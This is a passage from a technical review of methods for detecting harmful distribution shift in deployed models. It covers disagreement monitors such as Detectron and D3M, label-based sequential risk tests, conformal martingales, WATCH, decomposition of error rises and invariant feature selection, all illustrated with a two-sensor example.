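Another approach is to look for inputs whose labels the source data don't determine. If two classifiers fit the source data equally well but assign different labels to a new input, at least one of them is wrong there, and the source data can't show which.

The table applies this idea to the two-sensor example. The first comparison uses the reference predictor, x1 + 0.5·x2, and the simpler predictor 2·x1. The second allows any linear alternative, with a constant term, whose squared error in the source condition is at most 0.55, compared with 0.5 for the reference predictor. Disagreement is the mean squared difference between the two predictions.

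| Condition | Prediction error | Disagreement with 2·x1 | Largest disagreement with a near-equal linear rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| (a) Harmless shift | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| (b) Sensor offset | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.19 |
| (c) Hidden change | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Disagreement with 2·x1 rises only after the sensor offset, as an operator would want, but this result depends on a lucky choice of rival. When the comparison includes every linear rival that fits the source data almost as well, the harmless shift produces the largest disagreement, as it did for T². This happens because rivals with slightly different slopes diverge when x1 moves to 3. Disagreement therefore measures how uncertain a prediction is, and an uncertain prediction can still be correct.

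Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, turned disagreement into a test called Detectron. For each new batch, Detectron trains a classifier g to reproduce the training labels and to disagree with the reference predictor f on the batch. The loss that g minimises is proportional to

(sum over training data of the usual loss) + λ · (sum over the new batch of a disagreement loss).

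The disagreement loss is lowest when g spreads its probability evenly over the classes that f did not choose. With m inputs in the batch, λ is 1/(m + 1), so disagreeing on the entire batch counts for less than classifying one more training example correctly. Detectron trains up to five such classifiers, each on the inputs where the earlier ones still agree with f. The test statistic is the share of the batch on which at least one of them disagrees with f. Detectron repeats the procedure on 100 held-out source batches to find the normal range, and raises an alarm when the share exceeds the 95th percentile of that range. A variant replaces the share with the entropy of the averaged predictions, which measures how evenly they spread over the classes.

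Detectron needs the training data and a fresh round of training for every batch, which may be impractical in a hospital with private records and little computing power. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, proposed D3M, short for Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring, which avoids both requirements. It has three steps:

- Train: The reference predictor is a neural network with a Bayesian last layer, which gives a normal distribution over class scores for each input instead of a single set of scores. The prediction ȳ is the class with the highest average probability.
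- Calibrate: The monitor takes m held-out source inputs, draws scores for each input from its distribution, and then draws a class ŷ from the resulting probabilities. It does this K = 5,000 times and records the maximum disagreement rate, φ = max over k of (1/m) · Σᵢ 1{ŷᵢ(k) ≠ ȳᵢ}. Repeating this for 1,000 source batches gives a reference distribution of φ.
- Deploy: The monitor calculates φ for m new inputs and raises an alarm if it reaches the 1 − α quantile of the reference distribution, where α is the accepted false alarm rate.

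Suppose a batch has ten inputs, and each drawn class differs from the prediction with probability 0.1. The largest of the 5,000 disagreement rates will usually be 0.5 or 0.6. If that probability rises to 0.3 because the predictor is less certain about the new inputs, the largest rate will usually be 0.8 or 0.9.

D3M draws scores separately for each input rather than applying one rival model to the whole batch. Its statistic mostly reflects the predictor's own uncertainty, so D3M is more like the confidence-based methods than you would expect from the word "disagreement".

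### How well disagreement detects harmful shifts

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts that reduce accuracy. UCI Heart Disease has patient records from Cleveland and Hungary for training, and from Switzerland and Long Beach for testing. CIFAR-10.1 is a set of new photographs chosen to resemble CIFAR-10 closely. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of lymph nodes from different hospitals. The table gives the share of shifted batches that each method detected, for batches of 10, 20 and 50 samples. The table also includes the entropy variant of Detectron, which Ginsberg and colleagues reported but the D3M comparison omits.

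| Method | UCI Heart Disease (10 / 20 / 50) | CIFAR-10.1 (10 / 20 / 50) | Camelyon17 (10 / 20 / 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old-versus-new classifier | 0.15 / 0.51 / 0.98 | 0.03 / 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.11 / 0.59 / 0.59 |
| Test on the predictor's outputs | 0.13 / 0.22 / 0.46 | 0.07 / 0.05 / 0.12 | 0.16 / 0.38 / 0.87 |
| Detectron, disagreement | 0.24 / 0.57 / 0.82 | 0.37 / 0.54 / 0.83 | 0.97 / 1.00 / 0.96 |
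| Detectron, entropy | 0.45 / 0.88 / 1.00 | 0.35 / 0.56 / 0.92 | 0.97 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
| D3M | 0.38 / 0.25 / 0.69 | 0.40 / 0.45 / 0.74 | 0.89 / 0.93 / 0.99 |

The advantage of disagreement is clearest on CIFAR-10.1. The old-versus-new classifier flags batches there no more often than its false alarm rate, presumably because 50 photographs are too few to tell such similar collections apart. On the heart data, where the hospitals have different patients and record-keeping, it flags 98 percent of the batches.

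D3M's detection rate can vary widely between trained copies of a model. On the heart data, it averaged 0.69 with a standard deviation of 0.33 across ten runs, so one copy might catch nearly every shifted batch and another only a third of them. But with 200 samples, D3M detected at least 99 percent of shifted batches on all three datasets.

The comparison is also biased in D3M's favour. D3M ran at a false alarm rate of 10 percent, whereas the figures for the other methods match those that Ginsberg and colleagues published at 5 percent. Nguyen and colleagues chose D3M's settings partly for their detection rate on shifted data, and they counted only runs in which false alarms on source data stayed below 10 percent. Even at the stricter 5 percent level, Detectron's entropy variant beat D3M in every column except CIFAR-10.1 with 10 samples. D3M's benefits are that it takes less computation to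 run and doesn't need access to the training data.

### Staying silent after a harmless change

All three of those shifts are harmful, so the results don't show whether a monitor raises no alarm after a harmless one. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on the records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. They trained a model on data from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then applied it to each half-year from 2018 to 2021. The patients changed over time, but the model's performance hardly did. D3M rarely raised an alarm, and its false alarm rate was low compared with the other methods. The team then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on batches with a growing share of patients over 85. Performance fell, and all the methods detected the change.

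The theory behind D3M assumes, among other things, that the rule linking inputs to labels is the same in both conditions, so its guarantee does not cover concept shift. If the model class also contains that rule, a real rise in error implies greater disagreement, because the true rule is itself a rival that fits the source data and disagrees with f more often in the new condition.

Growing disagreement between f and its rival does not imply a rise in error, although a user worried about false alarms needs that guarantee. Nguyen and colleagues state that the implication holds if the input distributions differ by at most κ in total variation and the disagreement grows by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε bounds the models' source error. Total variation is the largest change in the probability of any set of inputs. The inputs on which f and its rival disagree form one such set, so the disagreement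 can grow by at most κ, and no real shift can meet the condition. The paper's bound on false alarms still applies to shifts that it defines as harmless in terms of disagreement, but these are not the same as shifts that leave the error unchanged.

D3M can also miss changes that are harmful by its own definition. A rival may disagree with the reference predictor more in the new condition than on source data, while the maximum disagreement over all rivals stays the same or falls because other rivals already disagreed a lot on source data. The detection rate is then of the same order as the false alarm rate, regardless of the number of samples. The paper's remedy is a more accurate reference predictor, which leaves rivals less room to disagree on source data.

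*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, tests false alarms more broadly. It studies prior-fitted networks, which are pretrained to predict from a table of labelled examples without further training. Its monitor, CALD, briefly adjusts the last part of the network to stay correct on some labelled source records while disagreeing with its original predictions on a new batch. When the new inputs are familiar, these goals conflict and keep the loss on the labelled records high. The conflict is weaker for unfamiliar inputs, so CALD raises an alarm when that loss is unusually low.

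They compared CALD with 15 other monitors on 14 shifts, counting a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points. Every monitor had a nominal false alarm rate of 5 percent on source data. Averaged over the seven harmful and seven harmless datasets, the results were:

| Monitor | Harmful batches detected | Alarms on harmless batches |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel two-sample test | 94% | 83% |
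| Highest class probability | 95% | 55% |
| GradOrth, a gradient-based monitor | 76% | 36% |
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 43% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 53% |

CALD with TabICL, a prior-fitted network, has the best overall balance, but its alarm rate after harmless shifts is 43 percent, far above the nominal 5 percent. Nguyen and colleagues chose CALD's learning rate for each dataset using data they knew to be shifted, although a fixed rate gave similar average detection. On a dataset about people's incomes, accuracy rose by 9.4 points in the new condition, yet 12 of the 15 other monitors raised an alarm on almost every batch.

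The paper explains why a monitor without labels can't always tell a harmful change from a harmless one. Let M be the set of inputs on which a classifier is wrong. Under covariate shift, the classifier's error changes only if the probability of M changes. A shift that only moves inputs among regions where the classifier is right does no harm, but a monitor that responds to the whole input distribution still detects it. Without labels, the monitor can't identify M exactly. In a simulation, CALD raised no alarm after a harmless move of 0.7 standard deviations but did after moves of 2.1 and 7.1.

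### The same input shift from two causes

Another way to estimate error is to use the labelled source records to imitate the new condition. Importance weighting, which Shimodaira used for refitting, averages the losses on those records with the weights

w(x) = P_T(x) / P_S(x),

the ratio of the target and source input densities. This is correct under covariate shift if the source records cover all the new inputs. Optimal transport instead pairs new inputs with source records so that the total distance between them is as small as possible, and gives each new input the label of its partner. This assumes that the shift altered the recorded inputs but left the true outcomes alone, as a miscalibrated sensor would.

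The two methods give very different answers in the two-sensor example, even with unlimited data:

| Condition | True error | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Harmless shift | 0.5 | 0.5 | 36.5 |
| (b) Sensor offset | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| (a) and (b) together | 1.5 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| (c) Hidden change | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Importance weighting always estimates the error as 0.5, because the expected error is 0.5 at every source input and so is any weighted average. Optimal transport gives the correct estimate for the sensor offset. But after the harmless shift, it treats the higher readings as a recording error and keeps the old values of y. The predictions rise by 6, so the estimated squared error rises by 36.

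*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern for a model that predicts which users will leave a music-streaming service. The paper distinguishes a change in the population from a change in the data pipeline that records it. If users listen less, their recorded activity falls and more of them are likely to leave. If the software fails to match some users with their listening records (a failed table join), it fills in zeros and recorded activity also falls, but the users are as active as before and no more likely to leave.

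The researchers simulated both changes and estimated the model's F1-score. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted leavers who leave with the share of actual leavers the model identifies. The table gives the average absolute error of the estimates over 30 draws. "No change" means assuming that the old score still applies.

| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
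|---|---|---|---|
| User behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join for half the users | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

After the failed join, importance weighting gives extra weight to past users with no activity, many of whom were about to leave. The new zeros include many active users, so P(Y given recorded X) has changed even though the link between true activity and leaving has not. Optimal transport goes wrong when behaviour changes instead, because it gives less active users the outcomes of more active ones. When both changes occur, each method does worse than assuming no change.

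Leest and colleagues separate the causes using information other than the feature values. Data pipelines can log whether a join succeeded, how old a stored value is and which software version produced it. If the log shows that joins now fail for half the users, the method applies the same failure to half the labelled source records. It then reweights those records to match the new population, using only features that the fault did not affect, runs the model on them and compares its predictions with the known labels.

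A plant could use a calibration log in the same way. If the log shows that x2 reads 2 too high, an engineer can add 2 to x2 in the source records and reweight them to match the new distribution of x1. The estimated error is then 1.5, which is correct for the offset whether or not the harmless shift is also present.

In tests with injected faults on real datasets, combining the two steps usually gave the best estimates. With missing values in the streaming data, the combined method's F1 estimates had an average error of 0.068, compared with 0.099 for importance weighting, 0.157 for optimal transport and 0.112 for assuming no change. On a loan-default dataset with the same kind of fault, assuming no change did slightly better, with an error of 0.029 against 0.034 for the combined method. In these experiments, the faults present were specified to the method. When four faults occurred together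 and only some were specified, the estimates improved with each additional fault specified.

The same approach can estimate how much repairing a fault would help, by running the test with and without that fault. In a twelve-week simulation on the streaming data, a failed join in week 6 affected many users, but fixing it would have improved the model very little. A changed payment mapping mattered more that week. In week 12, restoring an out-of-date activity feed would have lowered the F1-score.

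The method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8. None of the injected faults had caused the fall, and Leest and colleagues did not establish the cause. The share of users who left nearly doubled at the same time. Labels in this simulation arrived after 37 days, so an operator who relied on the estimate would have learned of the fall more than a month late.

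## What can a few labels establish about the model's error and the kind of shift?

Labels from the new condition measure the model's error directly, so they can reveal changes that no input monitor can detect. In the two-sensor example, the error y − f(x) has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.71 in the source condition. The harmless shift does not change that distribution, the sensor offset moves its mean to −1, and the hidden change moves it to 2. If an operator averages the errors on a few labelled readings and applies three-sigma limits to the average, two labels have an 84 percent chance of revealing the hidden change, and nine have an 89 percent chance of revealing the offset.

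These figures depend on two assumptions, that the operator knows how the errors are distributed and that the operator tests only once, at a time fixed in advance. An operator who monitors a plant for months usually can't rely on either.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

If an operator repeats a 5 percent test after every new label and the errors are normally distributed, the chance of at least one false alarm reaches about 37 percent by the hundredth label and approaches 100 percent if monitoring continues indefinitely. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated the problem with a standard confidence bound that should fail 10 percent of the time. The bound failed at that rate when they checked it once, at a fixed sample size, but soon exceeded it when they checked continuously.

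One way to limit false alarms from repeated testing is a Bonferroni correction. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried a version that gives test number i a share of 6/(π²i²) of the permitted false alarm rate. If that rate is 10 percent, the hundredth test requires a deviation of about 4.4 standard errors, compared with 1.3 for a single test. This is stricter than necessary because the correction ignores that successive tests use almost the same data.

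### A bound that holds at every step

Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with a chosen probability. Their monitor has three steps:

- Measure the loss on labelled source records that were not used for training, and compute an upper bound U on the source risk. The probability that U is too low is at most δ_S.
- After each new label, compute a lower bound L_t on the target risk. The probability that L_t is ever too high is at most δ_T.
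- Raise an alarm when L_t > U + ε, where ε is the tolerance.

If the shift is harmless, R_T is at most R_S + ε. A false alarm can then happen only if L_t exceeds R_T at some point or U is below R_S. The probability of this is at most δ_S + δ_T, however long the monitor runs.

The guarantee needs no assumption about which distribution changed, and it allows labels to arrive late. If the new condition keeps drifting, L_t bounds the running risk. The loss must be bounded, which squared error usually isn't, but an operator can count errors above a threshold instead. In the two-sensor example, 5 percent of errors are larger than 1.4 in the source condition and after the harmless shift, compared with 29 percent after the offset and 80 percent after the hidden change.

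The labelled readings also have to be representative. If a laboratory takes samples only when the plant is running steadily, the monitor can't detect errors that occur at other times.

In one simulation with 1,000 labelled source records, U was about 0.025 above the measured source error rate. With a tolerance of 0.05, the monitor therefore raised an alarm only when the lower bound on the new error rate exceeded the measured source rate by more than about 0.075.

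Podkopaev and Ramdas also tested the monitor on corrupted images. A digit classifier trained on clean MNIST images received digits that were blurred, covered with zigzag lines or moved off-centre. The tolerance was 10 percentage points. Only moving the digits was consistently harmful, although it is arguably the mildest of the three changes to a human eye. In another test, a model gave each CIFAR-10 photograph a set of possible labels that was supposed to contain the right one at least 90 percent of the time. Of three densities of artificial fog, only the thickest consistently caused harm above a tolerance of 5 points.

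### Making labels go further

The method in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* uses a second model to guess labels for the unlabelled inputs, then uses the few true labels to correct for errors in those guesses. The guesses can come from a larger network or from the reference predictor itself.

Suppose one time step brings n labelled inputs xᵢ with true labels yᵢ, and N unlabelled inputs x̃ⱼ. Let ỹ be a guessed label and ℓ the loss. The estimate of the risk at that step is

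R̂ = (η/N) · Σⱼ ℓ(f(x̃ⱼ), ỹⱼ) + (1/n) · Σᵢ [ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) − η · ℓ(f(xᵢ), ỹᵢ)],

where η controls how much the estimate relies on the guesses. For example, let η = 1 and suppose that the predictor disagrees with 10 percent of the guessed labels on the unlabelled inputs. On the labelled inputs it disagrees with 8 percent of the guesses but is actually wrong 24 percent of the time. The estimated error rate is 10 + 24 − 8 = 26 percent.

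The estimate is unbiased because the labelled and unlabelled inputs come from the same distribution. The two sums that involve guessed labels therefore have the same expected value and cancel, leaving the expected true loss. The estimate stays unbiased however bad the guesses are, as long as η depends only on data from earlier steps.

Bad guesses make the estimate less precise. The best η is proportional to the covariance between the true loss and the guessed loss. With one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs per step, a correlation of 0.8 between the two losses cuts the variance by 60 percent. If the losses are uncorrelated, the best η is zero and the method uses only the true labels. This happens in the two-sensor example if the guesses come from 2·x1, because the guessed loss then depends on e + h and the true loss on e − h, which are independent.

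Using the guesses can turn a loss between 0 and 1 into an estimate anywhere from −η to 1 + η, and this wider range loosens the confidence bound. The extra inputs therefore speed up detection only if they reduce the variance enough to compensate.

The gains in the experiments were modest. In one, a classifier received photographs that gradually became noisier. Each step supplied one labelled and 15 unlabelled images, and a deeper network guessed the missing labels. The risk passed the permitted limit at step 600. The prediction-powered monitor raised an alarm at around step 760 and the labels-only monitor at around step 800. A monitor that used no labels raised no alarm during the test.

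The unlabelled images therefore shortened the delay by about a fifth. The permitted false alarm rate was 25 percent, and a lower rate would lengthen the delays. In a similar test with squared loss, where the classifier supplied its own guesses, the alarms came at about steps 760 and 790.

In another of the paper's experiments, a monitored language model began to receive harder questions at step 200. The risk passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530. The quality of the guessed labels affected the average alarm time, which ranged from step 509 with the smallest of the five language models used for guessing to step 450 with the strongest.

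### Detecting a recent rise in error

Both monitors track the running risk, which is an average over all labels so far, so alarms are delayed after a long period of low error. Suppose 5 percent of errors are large for the first 1,000 labels and 29 percent are large after that. The running risk takes about 263 more labels to pass a limit of 10 percent, even with no allowance for uncertainty.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the current risk instead. They treat the test as a betting game in which a gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the loss will exceed a limit θ on average. After t labels with losses zᵢ between 0 and 1, the wealth is

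M_t = Π (1 + λᵢ · (zᵢ − θ)),

where the stake λᵢ lies between 0 and 1/θ and depends only on earlier labels. If the expected loss never exceeds θ, the gambler can't expect to gain. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ to at most δ, so the monitor raises an alarm at that level.

To apply this to the two-sensor example, let z be 1 for an error larger than 1.4 and 0 otherwise, with θ = 0.1, a fixed stake of 2 and δ = 0.05. A large error multiplies the wealth by 2.8, and any other result multiplies it by 0.8. When 10 percent of errors are large, the average multiplier is 1. The alarm level is 20, so three large errors in a row at the start trigger the alarm. The table gives the approximate number of labels needed after each change, based on the average growth of the logarithm of the wealth.

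| Condition | Large errors | Labels needed if monitoring starts at the change | Labels needed if 100 source labels came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Harmless shift | 5% | No alarm expected | No alarm expected |
| (b) Sensor offset | 29% | 22 | 143 |
| (c) Hidden change | 80% | 4 | 25 |

Unlike T², this monitor reacts most strongly to the most harmful change. But the last column shows that it can also be slow after the model has performed well for a while, because the gambler loses money during that time and has to win it back. Timans and colleagues note that detection takes longer when the shift comes later. They reduce the problem by calculating the stake from the model's recent losses, betting nothing while the average of those losses is below the limit, and by discarding labels older than a set window. A short window makes the monitor react faster but increases the risk of false alarms.

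One of their tests used data on a naval gas turbine whose compressor gradually deteriorates. They trained a model on data from the healthy state to predict a measure of the compressor's condition, with an interval around each prediction. The monitor checked how often the true value fell outside intervals of various widths. As the compressor deteriorated, the monitor eventually rejected nearly all the widths. In another test, on satellite photographs taken over several years, the betting method had the shortest delays of the monitors with a false alarm guarantee. A plain running average of the losses, with no allowance for chance, rejected some settings before they became unreliable.

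Podkopaev and Ramdas describe another way to avoid the burden of old data: start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any test does. The guarantee is weaker because a false alarm will eventually occur, but the average wait for one is at least 1/δ labels. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, apply a related method to model losses. They show that larger increases in risk take fewer labels to detect, on average.

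### Conformal p-values and martingales

Counting large errors ignores how large each one is. A conformal test keeps some of this information by ranking each new error against earlier ones. The score for each reading can be the absolute error |y − f(x)|. The conformal p-value of a new reading is the share of all scores so far, including its own, that are at least as large as its own, with ties broken at random. An unusually large error has a p-value near 0. If the data are exchangeable, meaning every ordering is equally likely, the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

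A gambler can bet against that uniform distribution. A simple bet multiplies the wealth by

h(p) = 1 + κ · (p − 0.5),

where κ is −1, 0 or 1. With κ = −1, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 1.49, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. The average multiplier is 1 when p is uniform, so the game is fair. The wealth is then a *martingale*, a process whose expected next value equals its present value. The chance that it ever reaches c times its starting value is at most 1/c. With c = 100, the false alarm rate is at most 1 percent. No single bet multiplies the wealth by more than 1.5, so an alarm takes at least 12 labels, however large the errors are.

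A conformal martingale tests for any departure from exchangeability, harmful or not. In simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, such martingales behaved much the same under slow harmless and slow harmful drift, and they consistently detected only sharp changes. If the shift came before the first reading, there were no earlier readings to compare it with. The martingales' wealth can also fall again as readings from the new condition accumulate and begin to look normal.

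### Tolerating mild covariate shift

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adapts conformal martingales to ignore covariate shifts that a model can handle. The method weights each earlier score by an estimate of P_T(x)/P_S(x), the ratio used in importance weighting. The p-value becomes the weighted share of scores at least as large as the new one. If the inputs move toward a region where errors were always larger, larger errors no longer count as surprising.

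The weighted martingale jointly tests the assumptions that P(Y given X) is unchanged and that the estimated ratio is correct. An alarm indicates that at least one is false. The 1/c limit on false alarms therefore does not protect against alarms caused by a poor estimate of the ratio, and the estimate is likely to be poor when the new inputs lie far from the old ones.

A second martingale uses only the inputs. When it detects a change, WATCH starts the reweighting, and the combination of alarms then suggests a diagnosis. The table applies this rule to the two-sensor example, assuming enough readings to estimate the ratio well.

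| Input martingale | Weighted martingale | WATCH diagnosis | Two-sensor example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | Mild covariate shift | (a) Harmless shift |
| Alarm | Alarm | Extreme covariate shift | (b) Sensor offset |
| No alarm | Alarm | Concept shift | (c) Hidden change |

The diagnosis is wrong for the sensor offset, which changes P(Y given X) as well as the inputs. The rule can't distinguish a concept shift that also moves the inputs from a covariate shift too large for reweighting. An operator who followed it might collect readings in the new range when the sensor only needed recalibrating.

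Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on real datasets with artificial shifts. On a survey of medical spending, they changed the mix of people after 500 of 3,000 test records in a way that did not harm the predictions. The ordinary martingale raised an unnecessary alarm, but WATCH did not. WATCH's prediction intervals became narrower while still containing the true value at least 90 percent of the time. On brightened CIFAR-10 photographs, WATCH raised an alarm only at the most severe of three levels of change.

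They then introduced concept shifts and compared the detection delay, measured in labelled records, with that of the risk monitors from Podkopaev and Ramdas. The first two columns of results limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 1 percent. The other two require only an average of at least 20,000 records between false alarms.

| Dataset | WATCH, 1% limit | Risk monitor, 1% limit | WATCH, average limit | Risk monitor, average limit |
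|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was three to five times faster than the risk monitor under the stricter guarantee. Under the weaker one, the gap was small for medical spending, and the two methods were about equal for bicycle rentals. The reweighting did not cause the speed-up, since the ordinary martingale was just as fast. The methods also detect different changes. The risk monitor recorded only whether each prediction interval contained the true value and looked for an increase in misses, whereas a martingale can raise an alarm even when the change in errors is harmless.

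On the medical data, the two martingales behaved as expected under mild covariate shift, extreme covariate shift and concept shift. These results are averages over 200 runs, so they don't show how often a single run would give the right diagnosis.

Prinster and colleagues later corrected the theory after finding a gap while using the language model Claude Opus 5 to review the proofs. The first four versions of the paper stated that the weighted p-values are independent under any joint distribution for which the weights are correct. The fifth gives a counterexample with three observations, in which each p-value is uniform but the p-values are not independent. The 1/c limit relies on independence, so the corrected theorem adds a condition called bag sufficiency, which allows a new observation to depend on the earlier values but not on their order. This condition holds for the covariate-shift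 hypothesis that WATCH tests, so the correction doesn't affect the experiments.

### Splitting a rise in error

With labels from both conditions, an analyst can estimate how much of a rise in error comes from a change in the inputs and how much from a change in P(Y given X). *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) does this by comparing the model's error on inputs that occur in both conditions.

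Let p_S(x) and p_T(x) be the input densities in the source and target conditions, and let r_S(x) and r_T(x) be the expected loss at input x in each. The method defines a shared distribution

s(x) ∝ p_S(x) · p_T(x) / (p_S(x) + p_T(x)),

which is large only where both conditions have many readings. Writing E_s for an average over s, the rise in risk is the sum of three parts:

- E_s[r_S] − R_S, the effect of moving from source inputs to shared inputs.
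- E_s[r_T − r_S], the effect of the change in P(Y given X) on shared inputs.
- R_T − E_s[r_T], the effect of moving from shared inputs to target inputs, including those that were rare or absent in the source condition.

For example, a plant that used to run at low and medium load may now often run at high load. The last two columns give the percentage of predictions with large errors.

| Load | Source readings | Target readings | Shared distribution | Large errors, source | Large errors, target |
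|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 75% | 25% | 60% | 4% | 8% |
| Medium | 25% | 25% | 40% | 8% | 8% |
| High | 0% | 50% | 0% | Unknown | 20% |

The overall rate of large errors rises from 5 to 14 percent. On the shared distribution, the rate is 5.6 percent with the source relation and 8 percent with the target relation. The 9-point rise therefore splits into 0.6 points from the move to shared inputs, 2.4 points from the changed relation and 6 points from the move to target inputs.

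The 6 points are less informative than they look because the source data contain no readings at high load. We can't tell from them whether the model extrapolates badly there or the relation itself is different, and the method attributes the errors to the inputs in either case. If the plant ran only at high load in the new condition, there would be no shared distribution and so no valid split. A turbine operator who has data only from 80 to 100 percent load has the same problem with every reading below 80 percent.

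Cai and colleagues estimate the split by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The classifier estimates the probability π(x) that an input x came from the target condition. With equal numbers of source and target inputs, they weight each source loss by π(x) and each target loss by 1 − π(x), so readings that could have come from either condition count most. This weighting reduces the effective number of labels when the overlap is small. In the two-sensor example, 100 labelled target readings are equivalent to about 65 equally weighted ones after the offset, and about 20 after the harmless shift.

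The sensor offset raises the expected squared error from 0.5 to 1.5 at every input, so the entire increase comes from the change in P(Y given X). With enough labels, the split correctly attributes the increase to that change, whereas the WATCH rule fails in this case.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on census data, with models that predict whether a person has a job. They trained one model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to the general population. Accuracy fell by 17.4 points, and the method attributed 17.2 of those points to the move from shared to target inputs. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy in the general population from 66 to 73 percent. When the training data included older people but over-represented young ones, the two input terms accounted for 7.2 points and the changed relation for 0.3. In that case, reweighting the existing records raised accuracy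 from 69 to 80 percent.

They also trained a model in West Virginia without information on education and applied it in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Accuracy fell from 70 to 61 percent. The method attributed 6.3 points of the drop to a change in P(Y given X), with a standard error of about 1 point, and 2.1 points to a change in the inputs. Adding education to the features and retraining on West Virginia data alone brought accuracy in Maryland back to 70 percent. The split showed that the relation between X and Y had changed, but choosing education as the missing feature required knowledge of the subject.

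## How can features with a stable relation to the target be found?

Cai and colleagues needed knowledge of the subject to choose education as the missing feature. If an engineer has labelled records from several operating conditions, statistical tests can do part of this work. They search for an invariant feature set, meaning a set I of features for which

P(Y given X_I) is the same in every condition.

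Invariance concerns only the features' relation to the target, so their own distributions may change. In the two-sensor example, the harmless shift changes the distribution of x1 but not its relation to y, while the hidden change alters that relation and leaves the distribution of x1 the same. An engineer who kept only features with unchanged histograms would wrongly discard x1 after the harmless shift and wrongly keep it after the hidden change. After the sensor offset, x1 is invariant, while x2 is informative but not invariant.

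Under covariate shift, the conditional distribution of the target given all the features stays the same across domains. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) assume this invariance only for some subset of the features.

### Testing subsets across source conditions

The basic test comes from Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, who wanted to identify the causes of a target. If nothing interferes with the target itself, its relation to its direct causes stays the same however much the other variables change. Its relation to its effects may not. The faster of their two procedures works as follows:

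- Take a subset of the features and regress the target on it, using the pooled records from all source conditions.
- Compare the residuals in each condition with those in the other conditions, using a t-test for the mean and an F-test for the variance, with a Bonferroni correction.
- Reject the subset if the corrected p-value is below α, for example 5 percent.
- Repeat for every subset, including the empty one, and report the features that all the surviving subsets share.

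The method selects a feature outside the true set of causes with probability at most α. The tests wrongly reject the true set with at most that probability, and if it passes, the features shared by all passing sets can't include anything outside it. The user doesn't need to know what changed between conditions. Peters and colleagues simulated 100 kinds of linear system and found that the method's rate of false selections was about 5 percent or less, while every rival method reached 40 percent or more in some systems.

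A cautious list of causes may predict poorly. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues point out that if all the source conditions are identical, no feature belongs to every subset that passes the tests, so the model can only predict the average. They use similar tests but then choose, from the subsets that pass, the one with the lowest error on held-out source records. The table compares the two rules on the two-sensor example, assuming plenty of labelled records from each condition.

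| Labelled conditions | Subsets that pass | Features shared by all of them | Passing subset with the lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | All four | None | x1 and x2 |
| Source, harmless shift | {x1}, {x1, x2} | x1 | x1 and x2 |
| Source, sensor offset | {}, {x1} | None | x1 |
| Source, harmless shift, sensor offset | {x1} | x1 | x1 |
| Source, hidden change | None | – | – |

The empty set passes in the third row because the offset leaves the distribution of y unchanged. The harmless shift rules out the empty set by raising the average of y from 0 to 6.

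In the second row, the lowest-error rule keeps x2 because nothing has yet disturbed that sensor. This is sensible if nothing ever disturbs it, but it leaves the model vulnerable to the first offset. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues confirmed this behaviour in simulations, where their algorithm usually kept non-causal features that no source condition had disturbed and usually dropped those that at least one had.

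### What the tests can miss

With a single source condition there is nothing to compare, so every subset of features passes the test. Peters and colleagues suggest splitting the records by another variable, which is valid as long as the target does not influence it. A plant engineer could split by outdoor temperature or by supplier of raw material. Splitting by x2 would be a mistake because y affects x2, so the relation between y and x1 would differ between the groups even in a stable plant.

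Low test power is more dangerous because an unstable subset can pass with no sign of a problem. A subset passes when the test finds no difference between conditions, and a test on few records often misses real differences. Suppose an engineer has ten labelled records from the source condition and ten from after the sensor offset. The pooled regression gives x2 less weight, which masks part of the offset, so the average residuals of the two groups differ by only 0.67, or 0.9 standard deviations. A t-test at the 5 percent level would miss this about half the time. The set {x1, x2} would then pass, and the lowest-error rule would select it. With 40 records from each condition, the test would almost always detect the difference.

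Merging similar conditions gives each test more records but leaves fewer contrasts to learn from, as Peters and colleagues describe. If the test level α is too high, no subset of features passes. As α approaches zero, every subset passes, and the method of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues becomes ordinary regression on all the features.

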